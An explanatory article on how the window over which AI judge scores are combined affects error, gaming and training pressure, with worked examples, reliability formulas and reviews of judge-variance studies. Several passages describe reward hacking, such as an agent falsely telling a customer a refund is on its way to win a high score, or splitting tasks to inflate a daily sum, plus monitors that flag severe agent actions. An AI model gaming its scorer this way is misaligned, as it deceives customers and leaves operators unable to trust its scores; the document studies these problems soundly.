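# How the aggregation window of AI judge scores affects error, gaming and pressure on the scored agent

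## What an aggregation window is and what it changes

An AI judge is a language model that scores the output of another model. Developers use judges where no answer key exists, for example to score a medical answer, a summary or a customer conversation. They use the numerical scores to train models, compare them and monitor them after deployment. For each use, a designer must choose an aggregation window, which is the set of outputs whose scores are combined into one number before that number has a consequence, such as a training update, a pass mark, a replacement or a bonus.

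Suppose an AI agent handles 50 customer support requests a day, or 1,500 in a thirty-day month, and an AI judge scores each finished task from 0 to 10. The operator could update the agent after every task, at the end of each day based on the mean of that day's 50 scores, or after a monthly review. The monthly review could use the mean of all 1,500 scores, or the judge could read the whole month's record and give it a single score.

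| Arrangement | What the judge scores in one call | Scores in the window | Consequences per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update after each task | One task | 1 | 1,500 |
| Daily mean | One task | 50 | 30 |
| Monthly review of the mean | One task | 1,500 | 1 |
| Monthly review of the record | The month's record | 1 | 1 |

### Four choices that are easy to confuse

An operator who reports scoring the agent "daily" hasn't specified what the judge reads, how many scores are combined, what rule combines them, or how far back the training reaches. A designer can change any of these without changing the others.

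The judged unit is what the judge receives and scores in one call. For the support agent it has so far been a finished task, but it could be a single reply. AWS already lets operators score a deployed agent by session (a group of related interactions from one user or workflow) or by the individual traces inside it. If the average support conversation takes six replies, scoring replies instead of tasks raises the number of scores from 50 to 300 a day. The window is still one day and the rule is still the mean, but the result can differ because a conversation with twelve replies now counts six times as much as a conversation with two.

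The aggregation window can change while the judge still scores one task at a time, as in the first three rows of the table. The window is measured in units of work, so adding judges does not lengthen it. At the US standards agency NIST, for example, several reviewer models read the same evaluation transcript, and each rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The published results count detections with an average confidence of 5 or more. Each average combines several scores of the same transcript, so the window is still one transcript.

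The rule for combining scores also affects the result. On a day when 49 tasks score 8 and one scores 0, the mean is 7.84, the median is 8 and the minimum is 0. A sum also depends on the number of tasks, so 60 tasks at 7 points (420) beat 50 tasks at 8 points (400) despite a mean one point lower. Inspect, the evaluation tool of Britain's AI Security Institute, makes the rule an explicit setting. The options listed in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* include the mean, the median, the most common score, the maximum and the probability that all of a given number of attempts succeed. Rules can also weight or discard scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to confident judges and excluded from the training update any response on which the judges disagreed strongly.

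The last choice is the credit horizon, which is how far back from a reward the training method strengthens or weakens earlier actions. It matters only where the scores train the agent. Suppose the agent writes a careful note in a customer's file on Monday, and the note makes that customer's next request easy to resolve on Thursday. Thursday's task scores 9. Training strengthens only Thursday's actions if credit stops at the start of Thursday's task, but it also strengthens Monday's note if credit reaches back a week. In both cases, the judge scores one task at a time and the window holds one score.

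Confusing the judged unit with the window does the most damage in the monthly review, because a single judgment of the month's record and the mean of the month's task scores are different measures. A judge that sees the whole record could notice that the same customer came back three times about a fault the agent had marked as solved each time, which no score of a single task can reflect. The judge could also let one lost refund outweigh a thousand polite answers, or ignore the refund entirely, because nobody has fixed the weights. A mean gives each task a weight of 1/1,500. The single judgment contains the error from one call, whereas the mean combines the errors from 1,500 calls, some of which may cancel.

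The same choice arises when scoring a single response. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI judges, describes two ways to get an overall score from scores for separate qualities such as relevance or safety. The separate scores can be averaged, or the judge can consider them and form an overall judgment. The survey also covers judges that rank several candidates or select the best instead of scoring them. The support agent's judge is the most common type, which gives each candidate a score.

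### Where the scores go

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models, which score outputs during training, do largely the same job as evaluation metrics, although the two research fields seldom cite each other. Reward models and evaluation metrics do differ in the window over which their scores are aggregated.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, used a very short window and a very long one in the same experiment. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, to answer health questions. A judge checked each response against a rubric, here a list of weighted pass-or-fail criteria. The weighted share it passed became the reward for that response alone, so the training window was one response. To evaluate the trained model, they had it answer 500 new prompts three times each, averaged the three scores for each prompt and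 then averaged over the prompts. The final figure rests on 1,500 scored responses, as many as in the support agent's month. The same judge model scored responses in training and evaluation, though the evaluation used rubrics that physicians had written.

Long windows are usual when the purpose is to compare models. In Petri, an open-source audit tool, one model tests another in invented scenarios, and a judge then reads each entire transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of more than 35 dimensions. Each score therefore covers up to 30 turns by default. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, a user can also repeat every scenario, say five times, and Petri averages the scores from the repeats unless the user chooses another rule, such as the maximum. Comparisons between models use many such scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 to the library and reported results for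 recent frontier models.

Monitoring mostly uses a window of one score, because an operator who wants to catch a deleted database can't wait for a monthly average. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) studied judges that read the full record of a coding session and rate its severity from 1 to 10. It describes one use in which every score above 8 triggers a review. OpenAI runs a monitor of this type on its internal coding agents. According to the company, as reported by IT Brief Australia, the latest version reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion, assigns each a category and severity, and alerts a team to investigate.

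An operator can also apply windows of different lengths to the same scores at once. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) advertises real-time alerts, and the service's dashboard shows trends. The support agent's operator could get an alert after a single task scored 0 and use the monthly mean to decide whether to renew the contract.

### How reinforcement learning uses a score

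A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and drawing one. Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The trainer has the model attempt a task, obtains a score for the attempt, and adjusts the model to make the tokens of a high-scoring attempt more likely and those of a low-scoring attempt less likely. This works even if the score never appears in the model's input.

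Whether a score is high or low depends on a reference point, since a 7 may be excellent for an angry customer with a lost parcel and poor for a password reset. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets the reference point from the model's own attempts. The model tries the same task several times, the judge scores every attempt, and GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each one. The result is the attempt's advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as entirely about a completion's value relative to its peers.

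Suppose that the support agent makes eight attempts at one refund request. (A live customer asks only once, so the trainer would use recorded or simulated requests.) The judge gives 6, 7, 7, 8, 5, 7, 9 and 7. The mean is 7, so the attempt that scored 9 has an advantage of +2, the one that scored 5 has −2, and the four that scored 7 have none. The original method also divides by the group's standard deviation:

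$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation of the eight scores, about 1.12, turns +2 into about +1.79. Tkachenko and colleagues only subtracted the mean. With either method, a judge that took two points off all eight scores would leave the advantages unchanged. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, the group provides no learning signal.

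Each of the eight attempts in a group keeps its own score, and the group mean is only a baseline for comparison. The group is therefore not an aggregation window, since the scores never merge into one number that decides the outcome for all eight. The batch is not a window either, because every response still pushes the model according to its own advantage. In the *Rubricon* experiment, each of the 152 updates drew on up to 64 prompts with eight responses each, or 512 responses. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a smaller model in the same way, with groups of eight, batches of 32 and 50 updates. The judge cost about $12 for the whole run, so scoring every attempt separately need not be expensive.

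In these examples the model receives an outcome reward, which is one reward for the finished task. GRPO then gives every token in the attempt the same advantage. If the support agent greets the customer well, looks up the wrong order and recovers in time to score 9, training strengthens the wrong lookup along with everything else. A process reward instead scores single steps or turns within the task. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a model scores each step and the method normalises these rewards across the group. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step to the end.

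For example, a four-turn conversation might have normalised rewards of +1, −0.5, +0.5 and +1. The second turn was worse than average, but if its tokens are credited with its own reward plus those of later turns, they receive −0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = +1, and training makes them more likely. With the same judge scores but a credit horizon of one turn, they would receive −0.5 and become less likely.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), discusses this question as backup depth, which is how far reward information travels back through a sequence. A related setting is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its value. The survey reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the factor to 1, so a reward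 at the end of a response reaches the first token undiminished. But an episode is usually one response, and credit does not pass between episodes, so a score given on Thursday does not reward a note the model wrote in a separate response on Monday.

Nothing in this procedure checks why an attempt scored well. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing the work that the score is meant to measure. Yang and colleagues recall a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for collecting items as well as for winning. It circled a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. An agent scored by an AI judge can exploit whatever the judge rewards by mistake. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests for one such mistake, checking whether machine-written rubrics give dishonest answers more points than honest ones on 169 tasks that the available evidence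 cannot settle. Similarly, the support agent might assure the customer that the refund is on its way when it is not. If the judge has only the conversation to go on, that reply may well score 9. Reward hacking requires no intent to deceive, only that such replies appear among the attempts and score above the group mean.

### Error, gaming and pressure

Aggregation windows can be compared on three properties. The first is error, the gap between the combined score and the score the work deserved. Every judge's scores contain some error, and the amount depends on the judge and the task. Independent error varies from score to score, as when the same conversation gets a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next, and averaging reduces it. Shared error, such as a preference for long replies, affects all the scores from one judge or prompt, so it is as large in a mean of 1,500 scores as in a single score.

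Openness to gaming is how easily the agent can raise the combined score without doing better work. The tricks that work depend on the design. For example, the agent can raise a daily sum by splitting one request into two tasks, or a daily mean by passing the hard cases to a human colleague.

Pressure is how much the expected consequence changes when the agent changes its behaviour, together with how often that consequence comes. If the support agent improves a single task from 6 to 8, the score used for a per-task update rises by 2, the daily mean by 0.04 and the monthly mean by little more than 0.001. If it improves every task by the same amount, all three rise by 2. How much either change matters to the agent depends on the consequences attached to the score. For example, an agent whose monthly mean is a thousandth of a point below the pass mark could lose its place.

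## Measuring how much of a single score is error

An operator who sees that a support conversation scored 6 can't tell from the number whether the work was mediocre, whether the judge is harsh, or whether the same judge would have given an 8 on another run. Measurement theory separates these possibilities by writing the score as a sum:

$$X_{ijr} = T_i + S_j + E_{ijr}$$

Here $X_{ijr}$ is the score that judge $j$ gives to piece of work $i$ on run $r$. $T_i$ is the true quality of the work, $S_j$ is the judge's severity (negative for a harsh judge) and $E_{ijr}$ is independent error, which changes from run to run. For example, if a conversation deserves an 8, the judge usually scores one point low, and chance lowers this run by another point, the score is 6.

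Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in the work. When one judge scores everything, its severity is the same in every score and adds no variation, which leaves

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_T}{\sigma^2_T + \sigma^2_E}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is a variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Reliability also equals the correlation between two sets of scores for the same work, provided that their errors are unrelated and equally large, because true quality is then the only thing the two sets have in common. So researchers can estimate reliability without knowing the true quality of anything.

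A judge's severity still matters when a score has to reach a pass mark, since a harsh judge fails work that deserved to pass. In GRPO, severity cancels out, as in the refund example.

The equation leaves out one thing. Judges don't only score high or low across the board. One may give extra credit for long replies and another for apologies, so they rank the same conversations differently. A fuller equation adds a term $P_{ij}$ for judge $j$'s particular reaction to work $i$:

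$$X_{ijr} = T_i + S_j + P_{ij} + E_{ijr}$$

This reaction recurs every time the same judge reads the same conversation, so an operator who only re-runs one judge will mistake it for quality.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose the operator picks 100 finished support tasks and has the judge score each one five times with the same prompt. The variance among a task's five scores averages 0.6, which estimates the independent error. The 100 task averages have a variance of 2.52. Independent error contributes 0.12 of that (0.6 / 5), and stable differences between tasks account for the other 2.4. The reliability of a single score appears to be 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.6) = 0.8.

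The operator then has other judge models score the same tasks, using prompts that word the same criteria differently. Suppose the judges agree on only 1.5 of the variance between tasks. The other 0.9 is specific to the first judge, so the reliability of its scores falls to 1.5 / 3.0 = 0.5.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, goes through the full calculation with simulated data. Three models each score 120 requests by learners of English, five times under each of four prompt wordings, which makes 7,200 scores. The variance splits as follows:

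| Source of variation | Share of variance | Do repeat runs of one judge expose it as error? |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between requests on which models and prompts agree | 67.5% | No |
| Models and prompts scoring higher or lower overall | 8.6% | No |
| Models and prompts ranking the requests differently | 17.2% | No |
| Differences between runs | 6.7% | Yes |

Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agree at 0.91 to 0.94. If we also count differences between models and prompts as error, the reliability of a single score is 0.74 for ranking the requests and 0.67 where the absolute level matters, as with a pass mark. These numbers illustrate the method and don't measure the quality of any real judge.

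The top row of the table also includes more than quality, because Kishore built a preference for longer answers into all three simulated models. Since the models share this preference, the calculation counts its effect as a real difference between requests. Only a comparison with the simulated human ratings revealed it.

Finding an error that every judge shares requires work whose correct score is already known. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short science answers, each with a ten-point checklist and a known verdict on every point. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, returned usable verdicts on 180 of them. On those answers, it gave credit for 10.4 per cent of the missing points and refused credit for only 0.1 per cent of the points present. A standard reliability statistic did not reveal this leniency, because it was nearly the same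 for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523).

Zhu also simulated how that statistic changes when the same judge scores different work. The judge was wrong on 4.72 per cent of points throughout, but the coefficient rose from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when they varied widely. This follows from the reliability formula, because a fixed amount of error makes up more of the total variation in scores when the real differences are small. A reliability figure therefore depends on both the judge and the work it scored.

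In the earlier example of eight attempts at one refund request, the scores had a variance of 1.25. If the judge's independent error has a variance of 0.6, as in the calculation above, it accounts for about half of the variance within that group but only a fifth of the variance across the operator's 100 tasks. An operator who measures reliability on a varied month of work will therefore overestimate how reliable the scores are for comparing attempts at the same task, as in training.

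The judge also has to produce a new answer on each repeat run. Anand (2026, *Ask Which, Not How Good*) found that the service handling the judge calls had returned a stored copy of the first answer for 99.8 per cent of the repeats. Run-to-run error appeared to be zero until Anand noticed the duplicate response identifiers.

### How well human supervisors agree

Work psychologists have measured the same thing in supervisors for decades, usually by correlating two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled the available studies and reported a mean correlation of 0.52 for overall job performance. If all disagreement between supervisors is error, almost half of the variation in one supervisor's ratings is error. When one supervisor rates the same people twice, the correlation is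 about 0.81. The gap is similar in the worked example, where re-running one judge gave 0.8 and using different judges gave 0.5.

*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) estimates reliability at 0.65 from 132 independent samples. Part of the rise from the 1996 figure may come from the weighting. One study, Rothstein (1990), supplied more than two-thirds of the employees behind the 1996 figure, and the newer method stops large samples from dominating the result. The update also finds lower agreement on ratings of managers (0.57) than of other staff (0.68), and recommends using job-specific figures rather than one overall average.

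Researchers disagree more sharply about what these numbers mean. Three meta-analyses of separate sets of studies each found 0.52, so the figure is unlikely to be a fluke. But two supervisors may disagree because they saw different work. One may know how an employee handles clients and the other how the same employee runs deliveries, so both ratings could be right. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues, in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, analysed two sets of supervisor ratings and found that differences connected with the rater explained over 49 per cent of the variance, while the employee's general performance explained a little over 27 per cent. When they treated even a moderate part of the rater differences as real information, reliability rose considerably. They also cite provisional reliability estimates of around 0.8 for occupations where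 two raters watch the same person at the same time.

The 0.8 figure is probably the fairer comparison for two AI judges that read the same transcript, because their disagreements come from how they interpret the evidence and what standard they apply. The argument about different vantage points would apply if one judge saw the agent's database lookups and the other saw only its replies.

Supervisors' ratings agree less when the employer uses them. In a database of 224 samples, the best estimate of agreement on overall performance was 0.61 when researchers collected the ratings for a study and 0.45 when employers collected them for administrative purposes such as pay and promotion. A supervisor whose ratings affect someone's pay may also want to keep that person motivated or avoid an argument, and administrative ratings tend to be more lenient. For a system that attaches consequences to scores,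 0.45 is the more relevant human figure. AI judges may not show the same drop, since they have no working relationship to protect. A developer could check by having a judge score the same work twice, once with a prompt that states what depends on the score and once without.

### Whether a longer record makes one judgment better

Supervisors agree more about people they have known for longer. Rothstein examined ratings of 9,975 employees in 79 organisations and found that reliability rose with the logarithm of the months of exposure. The correlation was 0.73 for ratings of how people performed their duties and 0.65 for ratings of their abilities. On a logarithmic scale, going from one month to two is the same increase as going from six to twelve. The relationship was strongest in the first 12 months.

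The human result may reflect how much the employees differed rather than how well the raters knew them, because reliability also rises when the people rated differ more from one another. When Rothstein corrected for differences in the spread of ratings, exposure no longer helped to predict the reliability of the duty ratings and added very little for abilities. The result therefore may not mean that an AI judge should read a month of work before giving a score.

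A longer record can contain evidence that a short one lacks. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk, including four kinds that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of these faulty runs, depending on the fault. It flagged the fault-free versions just as often, because its input was identical in both cases, so it could not tell the two apart. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught all of those faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. But scripted runs with one planted fault are an easy case, because in a month of real work the judge also has to find the few steps that matter.

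Judges appear to be less reliable on long records. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of three older judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised between 84 and 88 per cent of the real successes in the shortest third of the records, but between 18 and 48 per cent in the group with the longest records. Long records may come from harder tasks or different agents, so the analysis doesn't show that length itself caused the drop. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long sessions of computer use, describes a more specific failure, in which a judge confirms that the requested output exists but overlooks the one action that made the session unacceptable.

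In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with human experts on long documents rather than agent records. The documents included research reports, surveys and stories, and averaged more than 9,000 tokens. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material to compare against, matched the experts 67.4 per cent of the time. The average across all 32 combinations of judge and prompt was 56.4 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent they give as the random baseline for choosing between two outputs.

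Output length alone didn't explain the poor results, and what the judge had to decide seems to have mattered more. Chen and colleagues sorted the outputs in each dataset into four groups by length. Accuracy generally fell as outputs got longer in three of the six datasets, peaked in the second-shortest group in another, and showed no general decline in the remaining two (creative writing and medical reviews). On a task that mainly involved checking a final answer, giving the judges a reference raised their average accuracy from 55 to 82 per cent.

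One case shows how a long record can mislead an AI judge. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens but included only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87. A support agent's monthly record could lead to the same mistake if it contains one serious failure among many routine conversations.

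None of this work repeats Rothstein's comparison using AI judges instead of supervisors. A researcher could do so by having several judges score the same agents from a day's, a week's and a month's record, and checking whether the judges agree more as the record grows. The records would also need to contain known failures, since judges could agree more because they all missed the same thing. The idea that a month's record makes a single AI judgment more reliable is still an inference from research on supervisors, and the results on long outputs give some reason to doubt it.

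### Repeated calls to AI judges

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to pick the better response in each of 29 pairs. Each model judged each pair 50 times. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the model's own majority for that pair. The rate averaged 2.9 per cent for the 14 easier pairs and 23.6 per cent for the 15 harder ones. Yagubyan also varied which response came first, so some of these minority verdicts may reflect a preference for a position rather than chance.

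The models also scored each response on its own, from 1 to 10, again 50 times. Noise between runs made up 44.7 per cent of the variance in these scores. This noise had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score has a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points either way.

These numbers may not carry over to other work, because both judges are old models from one company and Yagubyan deliberately chose responses that were close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. As in Zhu's simulation, noise looks like a large share of the variance when the responses are similar in quality. If their true quality had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same 0.6 points of noise would have made up about 8 per cent of the variance. The 44.7 per cent is also higher than the judges' reported reliabilities imply, since 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini would put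 the noise at 42 and 23 per cent. The margin of error in points is more useful for other work, though it too is specific to these two models.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, removes part of this noise. At a temperature of zero, the flip rate fell from 13.3 to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9 to 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. A lower temperature can't fix disagreements that come from the wording of the prompt or the choice of judge. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two models' verdicts also differed on 7 of the 29 pairs.

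Small differences between scoring runs matter most when a system keeps whichever output scores highest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a test of eight successive outputs for each of 39 tables. One judge scored all 312 outputs three times and gave 68.6 per cent of them the same score every time, but the set of top-scoring outputs was the same in all three runs for only 16 of the 39 tables.

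*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, measured variation within a judge and between judges on the same scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o Mini scored the same output ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on which quality it was scoring. When GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 each scored the same output, the standard deviation across the three was 0.100 to 0.221. The spread between judges was two to four times the spread within one. The paper calls this a ratio of variances, but the figures are standard deviations, and the ratio of variances is roughly 5 to 17.

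Some of that gap came from differences in severity. On faithfulness (whether an answer stays within its source text), Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823. But the judges agreed about as poorly on the order of the outputs as on the scores themselves, so correcting for severity wouldn't have made them agree. They were applying different standards. GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, whereas Llama accepted links that a reader could infer. Averaging a hundred runs of GPT-4o Mini would give a very precise score, but it would still reflect the stricter standard.

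### Newer judges and tighter scoring methods

These judges all predate the current generation. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) tested two newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 378 player actions from nine runs of a scripted policy exercise. The judge decides how difficult an action is, and the roll of a 20-sided die then determines whether it succeeds. Epstein kept the rolls fixed and had each judge rule on the same actions again. Under a semi-rigid method, a formula proposed the difficulty and the judge could adjust the ruling, while under a free method the judge set the difficulty itself.

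| Judge | Outcomes that changed, semi-rigid method | Outcomes that changed, free method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

An outcome changes only if the new ruling falls on the other side of the die roll, so the judges changed their numbers more often than the table suggests. The repeats also ran about six weeks after the first runs, so any change the companies made to the models in between would count as disagreement. Neither point explains the gap between the two methods. The free method is closer to a typical AI judge, which receives a rubric and chooses a score, although Epstein has not yet tested whether rubric scoring behaves the same way.

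Replacing Opus with Gemini changed the outcome only about 3 percentage points more often than re-running the same judge would have, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that difference. But in *MÖVE*, the choice of judge mattered far more than the run. One likely reason is that Dalerci and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which suppresses differences between runs, while Epstein used the providers' default settings. An operator therefore can't assume that the two kinds of error will have the same relative size as in someone else's experiment.

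Epstein's totals were much steadier than the individual rulings. Under the free method, Opus reversed 47 of the outcomes that the formula alone would have produced, but the number of successful actions rose by only 9 because most of the reversals cancelled each other out. An operator who looks only at the overall pass rate would miss most of these changes, which matter a great deal if each ruling has its own consequence.

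Different AI judges can agree closely when the questions are narrow. *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in several languages, uses AI judges for two pass-or-fail checks, one on emails and one on notes. It reports that three judges agreed on 94.1 per cent of items and ranked the agents identically.

Anand's experiment is the largest of these, with 350,000 judgments. Nine judges scored answers from 42 AI systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand wanted to know how well a judge can tell the systems apart, so the error that matters most is disagreement between judges about which system is better. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, this disagreement limited a single judge's reliability to 0.60, however many questions the systems answered. The panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. With only the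 six current models as judges, the limit was 0.80 on MT-Bench and between 0.83 and 0.93 on three other sets of questions.

AI judges compare well with people by this measure. Anand reanalysed an older dataset of article summaries that experts and crowd workers had also rated. Disagreement about the summarisation systems, relative to the real differences between them, was 0.07 to 0.13 among AI judges, 0.34 among experts and 0.67 among crowd workers. The comparison covers one aspect of one dated task, and Anand acknowledges that it probably makes the AI judges look better than they are. Agreement among judges also doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Anand added more summaries and more judges, reliability on that dataset rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation with the experts' ranking of the systems rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

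Better instructions helped about as much as better judges. MT-Bench comes with its own scoring prompt, a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions. Using these instead of a generic rubric raised the single-judge limit from 0.62 to 0.80 with the same eight judges and the same questions. Asking the judge to choose between a system's answer and a fixed comparison answer raised the limit to 0.99 in a smaller test with 11 systems. But this method introduced a new error, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An operator can cancel most of that error by running every comparison in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

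## Choosing how many scores to average and over how long

Averaging reduces independent error but not shared error. If the two have variances of $\sigma^2$ and $\tau^2$ in a single score, the sum of $n$ independent errors has variance $n\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. The error in the mean of $n$ scores therefore has variance

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

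In the earlier example of 100 support tasks, the judge's run-to-run error had a variance of 0.6, and its reaction to each particular task had a variance of 0.9. Calling the judge five times on one task lowers the total variance from 1.5 to 1.02. Another 95 calls lower it only to 0.91.

The Spearman–Brown formula puts the same idea in terms of reliability. If a single score has reliability $r$, the mean of $n$ scores has reliability

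$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This comes from dividing the error variance in the definition of reliability by $n$. If all the error is independent, a reliability of 0.5 rises to 0.83 with five scores and 0.95 with twenty. Five calls to the same judge give only 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.9 + 0.12) = 0.60, and more calls cannot raise this above 1.5 / 2.4 = 0.63. An operator who puts the re-run reliability of 0.8 into the formula gets 0.95 for five calls, but that measures how well two sets of five calls to the same judge would agree, and the judge could be wrong both times.

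### More calls, more judges or more tasks

Repeated calls are useful when the operator needs a verdict on one piece of work, such as a disputed refund. Yagubyan estimated how many calls are enough by drawing smaller sets at random from the 50 calls on each pair of responses and checking whether the majority stayed the same. To match the 50-call verdict 95 per cent of the time, a majority vote needed 11 calls on average and 15 for the least stable pairs.

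Most pairs need far fewer calls. If the judge went against its own majority verdict at the average rate of 13.6 per cent on every pair, three calls would find the majority about 95 per cent of the time. Pairs on which the verdicts split almost evenly need many more. At a rate of 46 per cent, the highest for GPT-4o-mini, an operator would need more than 400 fresh calls to be equally sure of the majority, and would learn only that the judge slightly prefers one response. An operator can save calls by making three, stopping if they agree, and treating a persistent split as a tie.

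An operator can get some of the benefit of averaging repeated scores from a single call. The judge assigns a probability to each possible score before it writes one, and the operator can use those probabilities to calculate a weighted mean. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared this mean with the single most likely score, using GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. The mean matched human preferences better in 92 of 120 cases. Part of the gain came from breaking ties. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17 per cent of pairs, and the means ranked 72 per cent of those pairs correctly. Asking the judge to explain itself before scoring narrowed the spread of probabilities, which left less to average. These models are old, and the method works only where the provider reveals the probabilities.

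None of this changes the judge's standards, so an operator might add other judges. For $J$ judges whose errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the variance of the mean error as

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

The first term comes from the judges' individual variances and the second from the covariances between pairs of judges. The average has the same variance as one from $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. This effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$, so if errors correlate at 0.4, averaging even a thousand judges reduces variance no more than averaging 2.5 independent ones would.

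*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among nine models from seven families. On the main dataset, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, compared with 1.96 for five. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

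The majority vote scored 72.0 per cent on that dataset, and the best single judge scored 71.8. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving the more accurate judges more weight helped little. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' shared errors may be defensible answers. But the effective number was also about 2 on a benchmark where judges choose the better of two responses.

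Averaging judges still helps a little. Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems and used reward models to choose one. Choosing by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 10.0 per cent of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average single reward model. About 37 per cent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate combining rules they tried did clearly better than the mean.

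They also prove that only outside evidence, such as payment records, can expose an error that all the judges share. If every judge gave the support agent two extra points for telling customers that a refund is on its way, the scores would look the same as if those replies deserved the extra points.

For estimating the agent's general quality, it is usually best to use each extra judge call on a new task. The next table uses the variances from the 100-task example: 1.5 for real differences between tasks, 0.9 for a judge's reaction to a task and 0.6 for run-to-run error. It also adds a variance of 0.16 (a standard deviation of 0.4 points) for differences in severity between judges.

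| How the operator spends 50 calls | Error variance | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, 50 times on one task | 2.57 | 1.60 |
| One judge, once on each of 50 tasks | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Five judges, each once on the same 10 tasks | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Five judges, each on a different 10 of 50 tasks | 0.09 | 0.30 |

Making all 50 calls on one task leaves a large error because that task may be unusually easy or hard. Dividing 50 tasks among five judges gives the best estimate for the same number of calls, if the operator assigns the tasks at random. The table assumes that the judges are independent. If their severities correlated as strongly as the errors in Kohli's panel, the five would count as two independent judges, and the typical error in the last row would be 0.38.

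Splitting a group's attempts among different judges would be a mistake in GRPO training, because severity cancels out only if the same judge or panel scores every attempt.

### What more years of data do for teacher ratings

School systems face the same choice when they rate teachers by their pupils' progress in tests. Schochet and Chiang (2013), in *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, studied such ratings in the upper years of US elementary schools. They estimated that comparing a teacher with the average is likely to have an error rate of about 35 per cent with one year of data and 25 per cent with three.

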